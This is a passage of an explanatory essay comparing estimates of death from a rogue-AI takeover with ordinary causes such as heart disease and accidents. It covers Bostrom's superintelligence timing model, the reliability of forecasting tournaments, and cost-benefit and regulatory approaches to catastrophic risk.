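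Medical progress would change the ranking most for older people. Suppose rogue AI has a 5% chance of killing each person soon. For a 70-year-old American, that is far below the 22% risk of dying from heart disease over the next 30 years. If a treatment gave her the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, her risk of dying from any ordinary cause in those 30 years would fall from 97% to about 2%. Rogue AI would then be more than twice as likely to kill her as all ordinary causes combined. For a 20-year-old, the treatment would hardly change the ranking before age 50, because accidents would still be the leading ordinary cause.

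### If ageing stopped

If ageing stopped tomorrow and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average. This is because average remaining life under a constant death rate is 1 divided by the yearly rate, here 1 ÷ 0.0007. About 7% of people would die in the first century and half within 990 years.

Accidents would cause nearly half of all deaths if their share stayed what it is now among people in their twenties. The small yearly risk of a fatal accident kills few people within today's lifespans, but it would add up over many centuries.

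The same is true of catastrophes. If a person also has a constant yearly risk *c* of dying in a catastrophe, then

life expectancy = 1 ÷ (*m* + *c*)

share of people who eventually die in a catastrophe = *c* ÷ (*m* + *c*)

| Yearly risk of dying in a catastrophe | Life expectancy without ageing | Share it eventually kills without ageing | Share of today's 20-year-old Americans it would eventually kill |
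|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 years | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 1,250 years | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.07% | 710 years | 50% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 590 years | 59% | 6% |
| 1% | 93 years | 93% | 44% |

If people didn't age, an added 0.1% yearly risk of death would more than halve their life expectancy. The median expert forecast implies a yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war of about 0.024%, if a war kills a tenth of humanity. At that rate, nuclear war would eventually kill a quarter of people who didn't age, but only about 1.4% of today's 20-year-old Americans. AE Studio's *How Will You Die?* makes the same point about nuclear war with invented numbers, and adds that people who didn't age should be more cautious because they would have more to lose.

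These figures assume that the risk stays the same for centuries, which is a poor description of an AI takeover if most of the danger comes when the technology first arrives. Suppose AI has a single 5% chance of killing everyone, and ageing stops if it doesn't. AI would be a person's most likely cause of death over the next 150 years. Over a whole lifetime, however, accidents would kill more than 40% of people and AI would still kill only 5%. Stopping ageing would therefore put AI first over a lifetime only if the initial risk were very high or AI remained dangerous afterwards. (The 2023 simulation of people born in different years also assumes a cure for ageing.)

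### Bostrom's launch-or-never comparison

If the same technology could either cure ageing or kill everyone, people might live longer on average by taking the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

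He considers only the interests of people who already exist, a standpoint that philosophers call *person-affecting*. In his simplest model, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus the median age. A successful launch stops ageing and gives everyone 1,400 years, while a failed one kills everyone immediately. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

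(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

AI could be the most likely cause of death and still raise average life expectancy. At a 50% risk, AI would be far more likely than heart disease to kill a person, but average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 700.

The threshold depends heavily on how many years a successful launch would add. Bostrom calculates that it falls to 33% if people gain only 20 years. With the same gain, the threshold rises with age, from about 25% for a 20-year-old American, who already has about 60 years left, to 56% for a 70-year-old with about 16. Old and ill people have less to lose, so Bostrom expects the best launch date to be earlier for them than for young and healthy people.

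He adds that even a near-certain takeover might increase life expectancy, because it might not kill everyone. But the increase would require the AI to extend the survivors' lives. If a takeover were certain, killed half of humanity and left everyone else to age normally, it would cut average life expectancy from 40 years to 20.

### Waiting for safer AI

In practice, people could also launch later, once researchers have made the technology safer. The cost of waiting is that some people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years. If the risk of failure starts at *p* and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*, and death rates are *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it, the best time to wait is

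*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this comes out negative, the model favours launching at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. In the first year, waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points, which easily outweighs the 2.5% of people who die that year. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%, and another year would cut it by only about two points, so further waiting is a net loss in the model.

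The table shows how other assumptions change the result. Each row keeps the assumptions in the rows above it. *Discounting* by 3% a year means valuing years of life less the further away they are, so a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. Diminishing value means ten extra years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390.

| Added assumption | Launching beats never launching if the risk is below | Best wait if the risk is 20% now | If it is 50% now | If it is 80% now |
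|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | 72% | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume that the risk falls by 10% a year. The last three thresholds in the second column come from applying the paper's assumptions to the choice between launching superintelligence and never launching it. Discounting alone cuts the 97% threshold by more than half, because most of the benefit in the simple model comes from years people would live centuries from now.

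Bostrom also thinks safety research would speed up once researchers could study the actual system. He therefore favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In one version of the model, the technology is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, falling by 5% a year until then. The best pause after it becomes available is 1.3 years. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

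### How soon death rates could fall

In these models, the death rate falls to 0.07% on the day of a successful launch. Real treatments take longer to lower it, because doctors have to follow patients for years to show that a drug keeps them alive, and somebody then has to make and deliver it to billions of people. For these reasons, Bostrom himself expects AI just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates.

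If people kept dying at today's rate for 20 years after a successful launch, the launch-or-never threshold would fall only from 97% to 95%, because anyone who lived until the cure would still gain centuries. But with 3% discounting, it would fall from 44% to 21%. Most old people would also die before the cure arrived, since only a third of today's 70-year-old Americans will reach 90.

The 1,400 years is an assumption about a future technology, and current mortality statistics are little help in testing it. Death certificates record what killed people, so they can't show how many lives AI has saved. If AI helped doctors find some tumours earlier, the effect on deaths couldn't be separated from the effects of new drugs or less smoking in the national figures. A trial could measure that effect by randomly assigning patients to care with or without AI and counting the deaths in each group.

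If AI helps chemists find a promising molecule in one year instead of four, patients will get the drug three years sooner only if the trials take no longer than usual and the drug works. Finding molecules faster is therefore only limited evidence that AI will soon cure most diseases, because cures depend on the whole process of drug development.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for accepting a large risk is weaker if people could live much longer anyway. If other medical advances raised average remaining life from 40 years to 200, the launch-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 86%. At 700 years it would be 50%.

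Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait. He suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, since most people could expect to live until then. When he assumes that death rates fall to 0.07% as soon as the technology becomes available, the 1.3-year pause grows to 6.3 years, or to 22 years with an initial risk of 80% and half the discount rate.

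One reader objected that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The criticism is fair because his main results assume there won't be one. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considers that another reason to pause late, when AI can help most with medicine. But he also thinks such AI could raise death rates, for example by helping people make biological weapons.

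### Killing 97% so that 3% live long lives

Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The reader proposed a variant that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, but in the simple model it is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long.

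The reader argued that Bostrom's version is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk, draws a similar distinction. For people who care about their children, having children can partly make up for their own deaths, but not if everyone dies.

Bostrom replied that he meant the 97% only as the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, not as an acceptable risk, though his table of thresholds is titled "Acceptable AI-risk". He also argued that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a risky technology, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to reject the variant, but they don't show that average life expectancy is a sufficient guide to the original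 gamble, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it is.

### Consent and future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström says that Bostrom's analysis ignores what people want. He guesses that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

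The surgery comparison strengthens this objection, since surgeons normally need their patient's permission. A few companies or governments could make the decision about superintelligence for 8 billion people, including many who would refuse, and the objection would still apply even if people lived longer on average.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom leaves out future people, which surprises him because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. He worries that Bostrom can disown the conclusions as merely what one moral view implies, while policymakers treat them as advice. Bostrom has said elsewhere that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth studying separately. He also argues that governments already give much more weight to their current citizens than to people in the distant future.

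Others think that leaving out future people is closer to right. The forum essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that extinction risks deserve extraordinary moral weight, an idea it traces to Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*.

Even modest concern for future people can greatly delay the best launch date. One reader adapted Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the original model is after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32%. The adapted version allows a wait of about 22 years, when the risk is about 16%.

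## Whether counted and guessed probabilities can share one list

One reader of the 2022 forum post about a young British man's risks thought it was misleading to put AI and ordinary causes of death on the same chart. The chart made the figures look equally reliable, although the medical ones came from counting deaths and the AI ones were predictions of something that had never happened.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the objection further, arguing that the odds of human extinction from AI can't be estimated from past events, because nothing similar has happened, or calculated from theory, because no such theory exists. For asteroid impacts, scientists can use both craters and the laws of motion. The essay accepts that past inventions and disasters offer qualitative lessons, but says that numerical estimates aren't justified well enough for governments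 to act on them.

The forum poster replied that his life table was a forecast too. He had applied recent British death rates to the next 30 years, which assumes no great medical advances, no nuclear war and no pandemic much worse than COVID-19. He agreed that the AI numbers were shakier, but considered this a difference of degree.

Some people doubt that a one-off event can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, count John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics, and reply that every event is unique in some way. The death of a 70-year-old woman is also a one-off event. To estimate her risk from heart disease, a demographer has to group her with all Americans, with American women or with American women who smoke, and each group gives a different answer.

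Official rankings already put good and poor estimates side by side. The Global Burden of Disease study ranks dementia even though its estimated death toll has a very wide range, and prints that range next to it. But the study estimates deaths that have already happened, whereas nobody knows whether rogue AI will cause any.

The forum post's author was right that both numbers are forecasts, but forecasts of ordinary deaths are rarely far wrong over short periods, while estimates of AI risk can easily differ by a factor of ten.

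### What a tenfold error would do

A critic asked what would happen if the post's 3.7% estimate of the risk from AI were wrong by a factor of ten, which he thought a very small error for such a speculative estimate. If the risk from other causes stayed at 5.3%, AI's share of the total would fall from 41% to about 6.5% if its true risk were 0.37%, and rise to 87% if it were 37%. He argued that this range was too wide to justify calling AI the young man's most likely cause of early death.

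Rogue AI would still rank first if its true risk were half the estimate, but perhaps not if it were a third, because the risk from the largest other cause could be as high as 1.3%.

In some simple cases, it makes sense to call a poorly understood event more likely than a well understood one. The post's author asked whether anyone could ever do this, and the critic thought it would be a strange thing to state definitively. But suppose someone can win the same prize by betting either that a bent coin will land heads or that a fair die will land on six. She doesn't know which way the coin is bent, so she has no reason to think heads less likely than tails. She should bet on the coin, even though she knows the exact probability for the die and very little about the probability for the coin.

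### What an error range on one event can mean

The critic also wanted the chart to show error ranges. A range for a death count has a fairly clear meaning, because researchers are estimating a true number. An AI takeover in the next 30 years will either happen or not, and no one could tell from the outcome whether the probability had been 0.5%, 5% or 50%. The post's author therefore asked what it would mean to give a range of 0.5% to 50% instead of 5%.

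He was open to the idea that such a range describes what he might believe after much more thought. Suppose two people both put their risk from AI at 5%. One has studied the subject for years and doesn't expect to change her mind much. The other thinks a month of reading would move him to either 1% or 9%, with equal chances. For now, both should treat their risk as 5%, but the second person has more to gain from reading.

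A range also affects the best single estimate. If someone thinks 0.5%, 5% and 50% are equally likely, their overall probability is the average, 18.5%. Averaging the forum post's 3.7% with a tenth of it and ten times it gives 13.7%. Allowing for an error of the same factor in either direction therefore makes AI rank higher.

The critic's range would lower AI's rank only if the original estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. There is some reason to think it was, since the post's author said his numbers were plausibly biased well upwards. He explained that almost everyone who had seriously analysed the question was already inclined to worry about AI.

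Another commenter warned that ranges can create false confidence, because many people assume a range around a made-up probability is more rigorous than the probability alone. That is a good reason to say where a range comes from.

### Why the average can be far above the median

When forecasters' estimates differ by large multiples, the method of combining them can matter more than any single estimate. Suppose nine forecasters put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 5.1%, nearly all of it due to the tenth forecaster.

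The *geometric mean* of ten estimates is the tenth root of their product. In this example it is about 0.19%. It reduces the influence of very high answers and increases that of very low ones. Freitas-Groff calculated both kinds of average, with more weight on the comparisons he found most informative:

| What he measured | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of species that die out when a far more intelligent or capable one arrives | 6.7% | 0.52% |
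| Share of products with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Chance of human extinction from other known threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

The two averages differ by a factor of between 13 and 36, although they use the same data.

A single answer of zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion* avoids this by leaving out zeros when it combines answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but this removes the most sceptical participants.

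In the Tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. If each forecaster is equally likely to have the right probability, the ordinary average is the best summary, and the highest estimates largely determine it. If very high estimates are mostly mistakes, the median is better.

A median can also look more certain than it is. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader noticed that the 95% intervals for the total risk of extinction were narrow, with the top of the superforecasters' interval only twice the bottom. Another reader explained that the interval described the group's typical answer, not each forecaster's own uncertainty. A narrow interval therefore suggests that similar people would give a similar median,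 which could still be wrong.

### Who made the forecasts

About 42% of the Tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited time and money, and many of them worry about AI. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which made them more willing to accept arguments for extinction risk. That is plausible, but nobody measured the participants' personalities.

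The superforecasters may be less biased in this way, but they earned their reputation on questions about events no more than two years away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because forecasters get feedback on their accuracy too slowly, and because it is hard to find short-term events that show who is right about the long term.

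The disagreement was also greatest over the shortest periods, which is a particular problem for claims about the next few years. The median AI expert's probability of extinction from AI was 8 times the median superforecaster's for 2100 and 200 times for 2030.

### How the forecasters have done so far

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the Tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. One of those outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

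Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is some support for using medians.

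These results cast doubt on the superforecasters' expectations about when powerful AI will arrive, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would take over or how many people would die. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, so early results can do little to confirm or refute those long-range forecasts.

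More discussion may not help either. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up study in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The study brought together 22 people in two groups, a worried group that put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.1%. They spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates barely changed. Of the questions they found that would be answered by 2030, even the most useful was likely to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

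The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a disaster such as AI causing extinction or killing at least half of humanity, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Timing still matters greatly when ranking the dangers to people alive today, because a disaster in the year 2500 would kill none of them.

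### How the answer format changes the answer

The Tournament's researchers also surveyed members of the public, who gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people some known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

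For a young American who would otherwise live until 2100, the first answer would make extinction from AI a more likely cause of death than a car crash. The second would make it a hundred times less likely than lightning, though nobody's arguments had changed between the two surveys.

The lower figure may not be closer to what people believe. When the researchers removed the smallest of the known probabilities, several people chose the smallest one left. They may have meant only that the risk was very low. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. People with little practice estimating rare events may use both 15% and 1 in 30 million to mean "unlikely".

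Knowing one probability can help someone estimate another. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the chance of dying from lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000.

At the time of the interview, the researchers had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The effect is probably smaller for people who work with probabilities or had already settled on a number. But the change among the public was 600,000-fold, so even a far smaller effect could alter AI's rank. The format of a question doesn't affect the count of heart disease deaths, which comes from death certificates.

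### When past averages mislead

Death counts are a good guide to ordinary causes because they change little from year to year. But deaths from wars and epidemics are *heavy-tailed*, which means a few enormous events account for much of the total.

Suppose a danger has a 5% chance each year of killing 1 million people, a 1% chance of killing 10 million, a 0.2% chance of killing 100 million and a 0.04% chance of killing 1 billion. Each tenfold increase in deaths is a fifth as likely, as in the epidemics since 1600 that Marani and colleagues studied. On average, this danger would kill 750,000 people a year. But nearly four centuries in five would pass without either of the two largest disasters, and deaths in those centuries would average only about 150,000 a year. A historian who estimated the danger from the deaths in one of those centuries would typically think it about a fifth as deadly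 as it is.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb found that the death tolls of epidemics over about 2,500 years had an extremely heavy tail. Taleb has argued that single-number forecasts are of little use for such dangers, and that getting better at predicting whether an event will happen doesn't show how bad it could be. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on superforecasters, replied with colleagues that people can improve their probability estimates and still prepare for extremes.

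Both points apply to a personal risk, which depends on the probability of an event and the share of people it would kill. But that share can't exceed 100%, so a person's risk can't exceed the probability of the event.

A record with no disasters is even harder to interpret. Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that a feared invention causes extinction, given that none has so far. For *n* past inventions without an extinction, his method gives 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1), which is about 0.6% for eighty inventions and about 6% for seven. His estimates span almost exactly that range because he counted inventions both individually and in broad categories. He also notes that people can only look back on a history they survived, so the record may understate the danger.

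### When the model itself may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that if an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is much higher than that. They were writing partly about assurances that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, couldn't destroy the Earth.

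If *g* is the probability that the argument is sound, *p* the risk if it is and *b* the risk if it isn't, then

total risk = (*g* × *p*) + ((1 − *g*) × *b*)

Suppose someone reads an argument that the risk of dying in an AI takeover is 1 in 10 million. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case she would put the risk at 1%. Her overall estimate is (0.95 × 0.0000001) + (0.05 × 0.01), or about 0.05%. That is 1 in 2,000, or 5,000 times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

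The same doubt hardly changes a large, well-measured risk. If there is a 5% chance that the 22% lifetime risk from heart disease should be 10%, the combined estimate is still 21.4%. Doubt can also lower a high estimate. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument that AI will kill 99% of people is right, and would put her risk at 5% if it is wrong. Her combined estimate is then 52%.

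Serious mistakes happen even in careful work. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

However, the formula can't show that a risk is high, because *b* is also a guess. If the person in the AI example had set *b* at 1 in a million instead of 1%, the total would be about 1 in 7 million. For asteroids, the craters limit how large *b* could reasonably be even if the physics is wrong, but there is no similar record for AI. Anyone who gives a tiny probability for AI therefore needs to explain why they are so confident in their reasoning as well as the result.

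### How to put both kinds of number on one list

Karger defends publishing uncertain forecasts because people making decisions about these risks already rely on forecasts, usually unstated ones. He says experts and superforecasters might both be wrong, but that others can use their numbers to say where they disagree. A list can keep that benefit without presenting guesses as counts. The example below is for a 20-year-old American over roughly 30 years.

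| Cause | Risk of death | Kind of estimate | Source and main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.3% or more | Counted, then projected | 2024 death rates stay the same |
| Natural pandemic | About 0.6% | Modelled | Madhav and colleagues' simulations, adjusted for age and country |
| Nuclear war | 0.014% to 2.1% | Judged | Superforecasters' and experts' medians for a war that kills over 10 million; 1% to 30% of people die |
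| Rogue AI | 0.65% to 20% | Judged | A 2.6% to 22% chance of takeover, from a critical review and Christiano; 25% to 90% of people die; periods vary |

The low end of the ranges for nuclear war and AI combines a low estimate of the event's probability with a low share of people killed, and the high end combines a high estimate with a high share. These ranges are not 95% intervals, and the true risk could lie outside them. The risk of dying in an accident falls inside both ranges, so the order of these three causes depends on which assumptions the reader accepts.

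Each judged figure should come with a definition of the event that the forecasters considered, including any threshold such as 10 million deaths. The list should also show whether the figure is a median or an average, how many people answered, and how the researchers chose them. It should include the question's wording and answer format, since the public's answers changed so much between formats. It should also give the date of the forecast, because some people who gave forecasts before ChatGPT came out would probably answer differently now.

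## What a ranking by probability of death leaves out

Peter Sandman, the risk communication consultant who traced the history of the 2016 car-crash comparison, has long used two imaginary hazards to show how people respond to danger. One kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country. The other has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people within the next decade. Both kill an average of 50 people a year. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman says the public would probably accept the scattered deaths but certainly not the threat to the neighbourhood.

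Ranking causes by each person's own risk would capture part of the difference. Each resident of the neighbourhood has a 10% chance of dying this way within ten years. Each person in a country of 240 million has about a 1 in 480,000 chance of being among the scattered deaths over the same period.

A ranking by probability of death doesn't show whether people would die separately or together. Suppose each member of a family of four has a 1% risk of death. If the risks are independent, there is a 3.9% chance that at least one of them dies. If the risk comes entirely from a single disaster that would kill all four, that chance is 1%, but nobody would be left. Each person's risk is the same in both situations, yet a parent could reasonably prefer either one.

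### How regulators treat large accidents

Safety regulators have to decide whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. For a site such as a chemical plant, engineers estimate how often each possible accident would happen and how many people it would kill. They then draw an *F–N curve*, which shows the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people. Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph and ask the operator to keep the plant's curve below it.

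If the limit is a constant divided by *N*, accidents that kill at least 100 people must be a tenth as frequent as those that kill at least 10. Large and small accidents may then contribute equally to the average death toll, so the rule is neutral about size. A long-standing Dutch guideline for hazardous sites divided by *N*² instead, which is much stricter about large accidents:

| Accidents that kill at least | Neutral limit, per year | Dutch guideline, per year |
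|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 people | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a benchmark of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident at a single site that kills 50 or more people. Analysts often extend it to accidents of other sizes with the neutral slope.

People who favour stricter limits for large accidents argue that a disaster does more harm than its death toll suggests, because it can overwhelm hospitals and destroy the community that would have helped the survivors. Estimates for rare, large accidents are also less reliable, which is a reason to leave a wider safety margin. The main argument against stricter limits is that they can lead to more deaths overall. If preventing a death costs $20 million in large accidents and $10 million in small ones, a government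 that spends its money on the large ones saves half as many people as it would by spending the same amount on the small ones.

Nobody designed these rules for the end of civilisation, and they give extreme results when applied to it. Even with the neutral slope, the British benchmark would allow an accident that killed 4 billion people only once in 400 billion years. A 10% chance of such a disaster over 30 years is more than a billion times that limit. A regulator who used anything like the ordinary rules would reject AI risks far smaller than those in most of the forecasts. That doesn't show what the limit for AI should be, since AI could bring much larger benefits than a chemical plant.

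### Years lost, and who can reduce the risk

Measuring years of life lost instead of deaths makes AI look worse for young people. A 20-year-old American has about 60 years left, so a 5% risk of dying in an AI takeover soon would shorten her life expectancy by about 3 years. Heart disease shortens it by about the same amount, because she has a 22% chance of dying from it but would lose only about 13 years on average if she did. The risk from AI would have to be about 18% to make it her most likely cause of death, but only about 5% for it to take more years from her life expectancy than heart disease does.

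Neither measure shows what anyone can do about a danger. Sandman points out that any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, such as wearing a seat belt, slowing down and staying off the roads late at night, when more drivers are drunk. Few people could make a similar list for an AI takeover, and its items would be more controversial. Asteroids rank far below both car crashes and AI takeover, but astronomers could greatly reduce the estimated risk by looking for them. Money can therefore be better spent on a low-ranking danger than on a high-ranking one if the low-ranking one is cheap to reduce.

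The ranking also leaves out who benefits from reducing each risk. Someone who wears a seat belt gets most of the benefit herself. Suppose instead that she spends her career on AI safety and lowers the chance of a takeover by 1 in 10 million. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, her work saves about 415 lives on average, but it lowers her own risk of death by only 1 in 20 million. An American runs that much risk of dying in a road crash every three or four hours, averaged over day and night.

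The 2022 forum post on a young man's risks accepts this point, saying that his 3.7% risk from AI is probably not enough to justify working on the problem for selfish reasons, just as people don't work on climate change for selfish reasons.

### The ordinary case for spending more

Governments can pay for protection that would make little sense for one person to buy. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it counts only the benefits to people alive today.

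They use the same method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*. By this method, a safety measure is justified if the lives it saves are valued at more than it costs.

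Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% risk over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which they say is about ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

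They propose a package of measures including prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would lower each American's risk of dying in one by about 0.055 points and save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years, which is still well above the cost.

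About four-fifths of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting anyone born later. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. With less cautious ones (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is the 0.1 points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what people know about this one. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and with their cautious inputs the package would fail a cost-benefit test if the true figure were below about one in 1,600. Some measures could also backfire. For example, safety research might speed up AI development by making AI more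 useful.

They also assume, as Leigh did, that Ord's existential catastrophes would be deadly. If only half of those caused by AI killed at least 5 billion people, the total risk over the century would fall from 17% to about 12%. This somewhat weakens the case for the package, but probably not for its AI research, which they expect to cost at most $10 billion. With the same cautious inputs, that research would be worth its cost if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

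One critic doubted that such calculations would persuade voters or politicians, many of whom find cost-benefit analysis boring or even repellent. Shulman and Thornley replied that they were proposing a test for deciding which measures to fund, and that campaigners could use other arguments as well.

### How people judge what is likely to kill

Most people misjudge how common even ordinary causes of death are. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to compare 106 pairs of causes of death in the United States. For each pair, participants chose the more common cause and estimated how many times more common it was.

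Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes as the more common cause of death. The students' average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about 20 times as many.

In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told people that motor-vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The table shows some of the results:

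| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People tended to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. They also gave relatively high estimates for dramatic causes and low ones for quiet diseases, so they judged homicide to be almost as common as stroke. Warning participants about these biases did not improve their answers. Newspapers have a similar bias. In the local paper the researchers examined, homicide appeared 278 times and all diseases together 111 times, although disease killed about 92 times as many people. Later research has found only limited evidence that distorted coverage explains people's errors.

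These results are a reason to distrust anyone's gut feeling about where AI ranks. They don't show whether that feeling places AI too high or too low, because there is no correct figure to compare it with.

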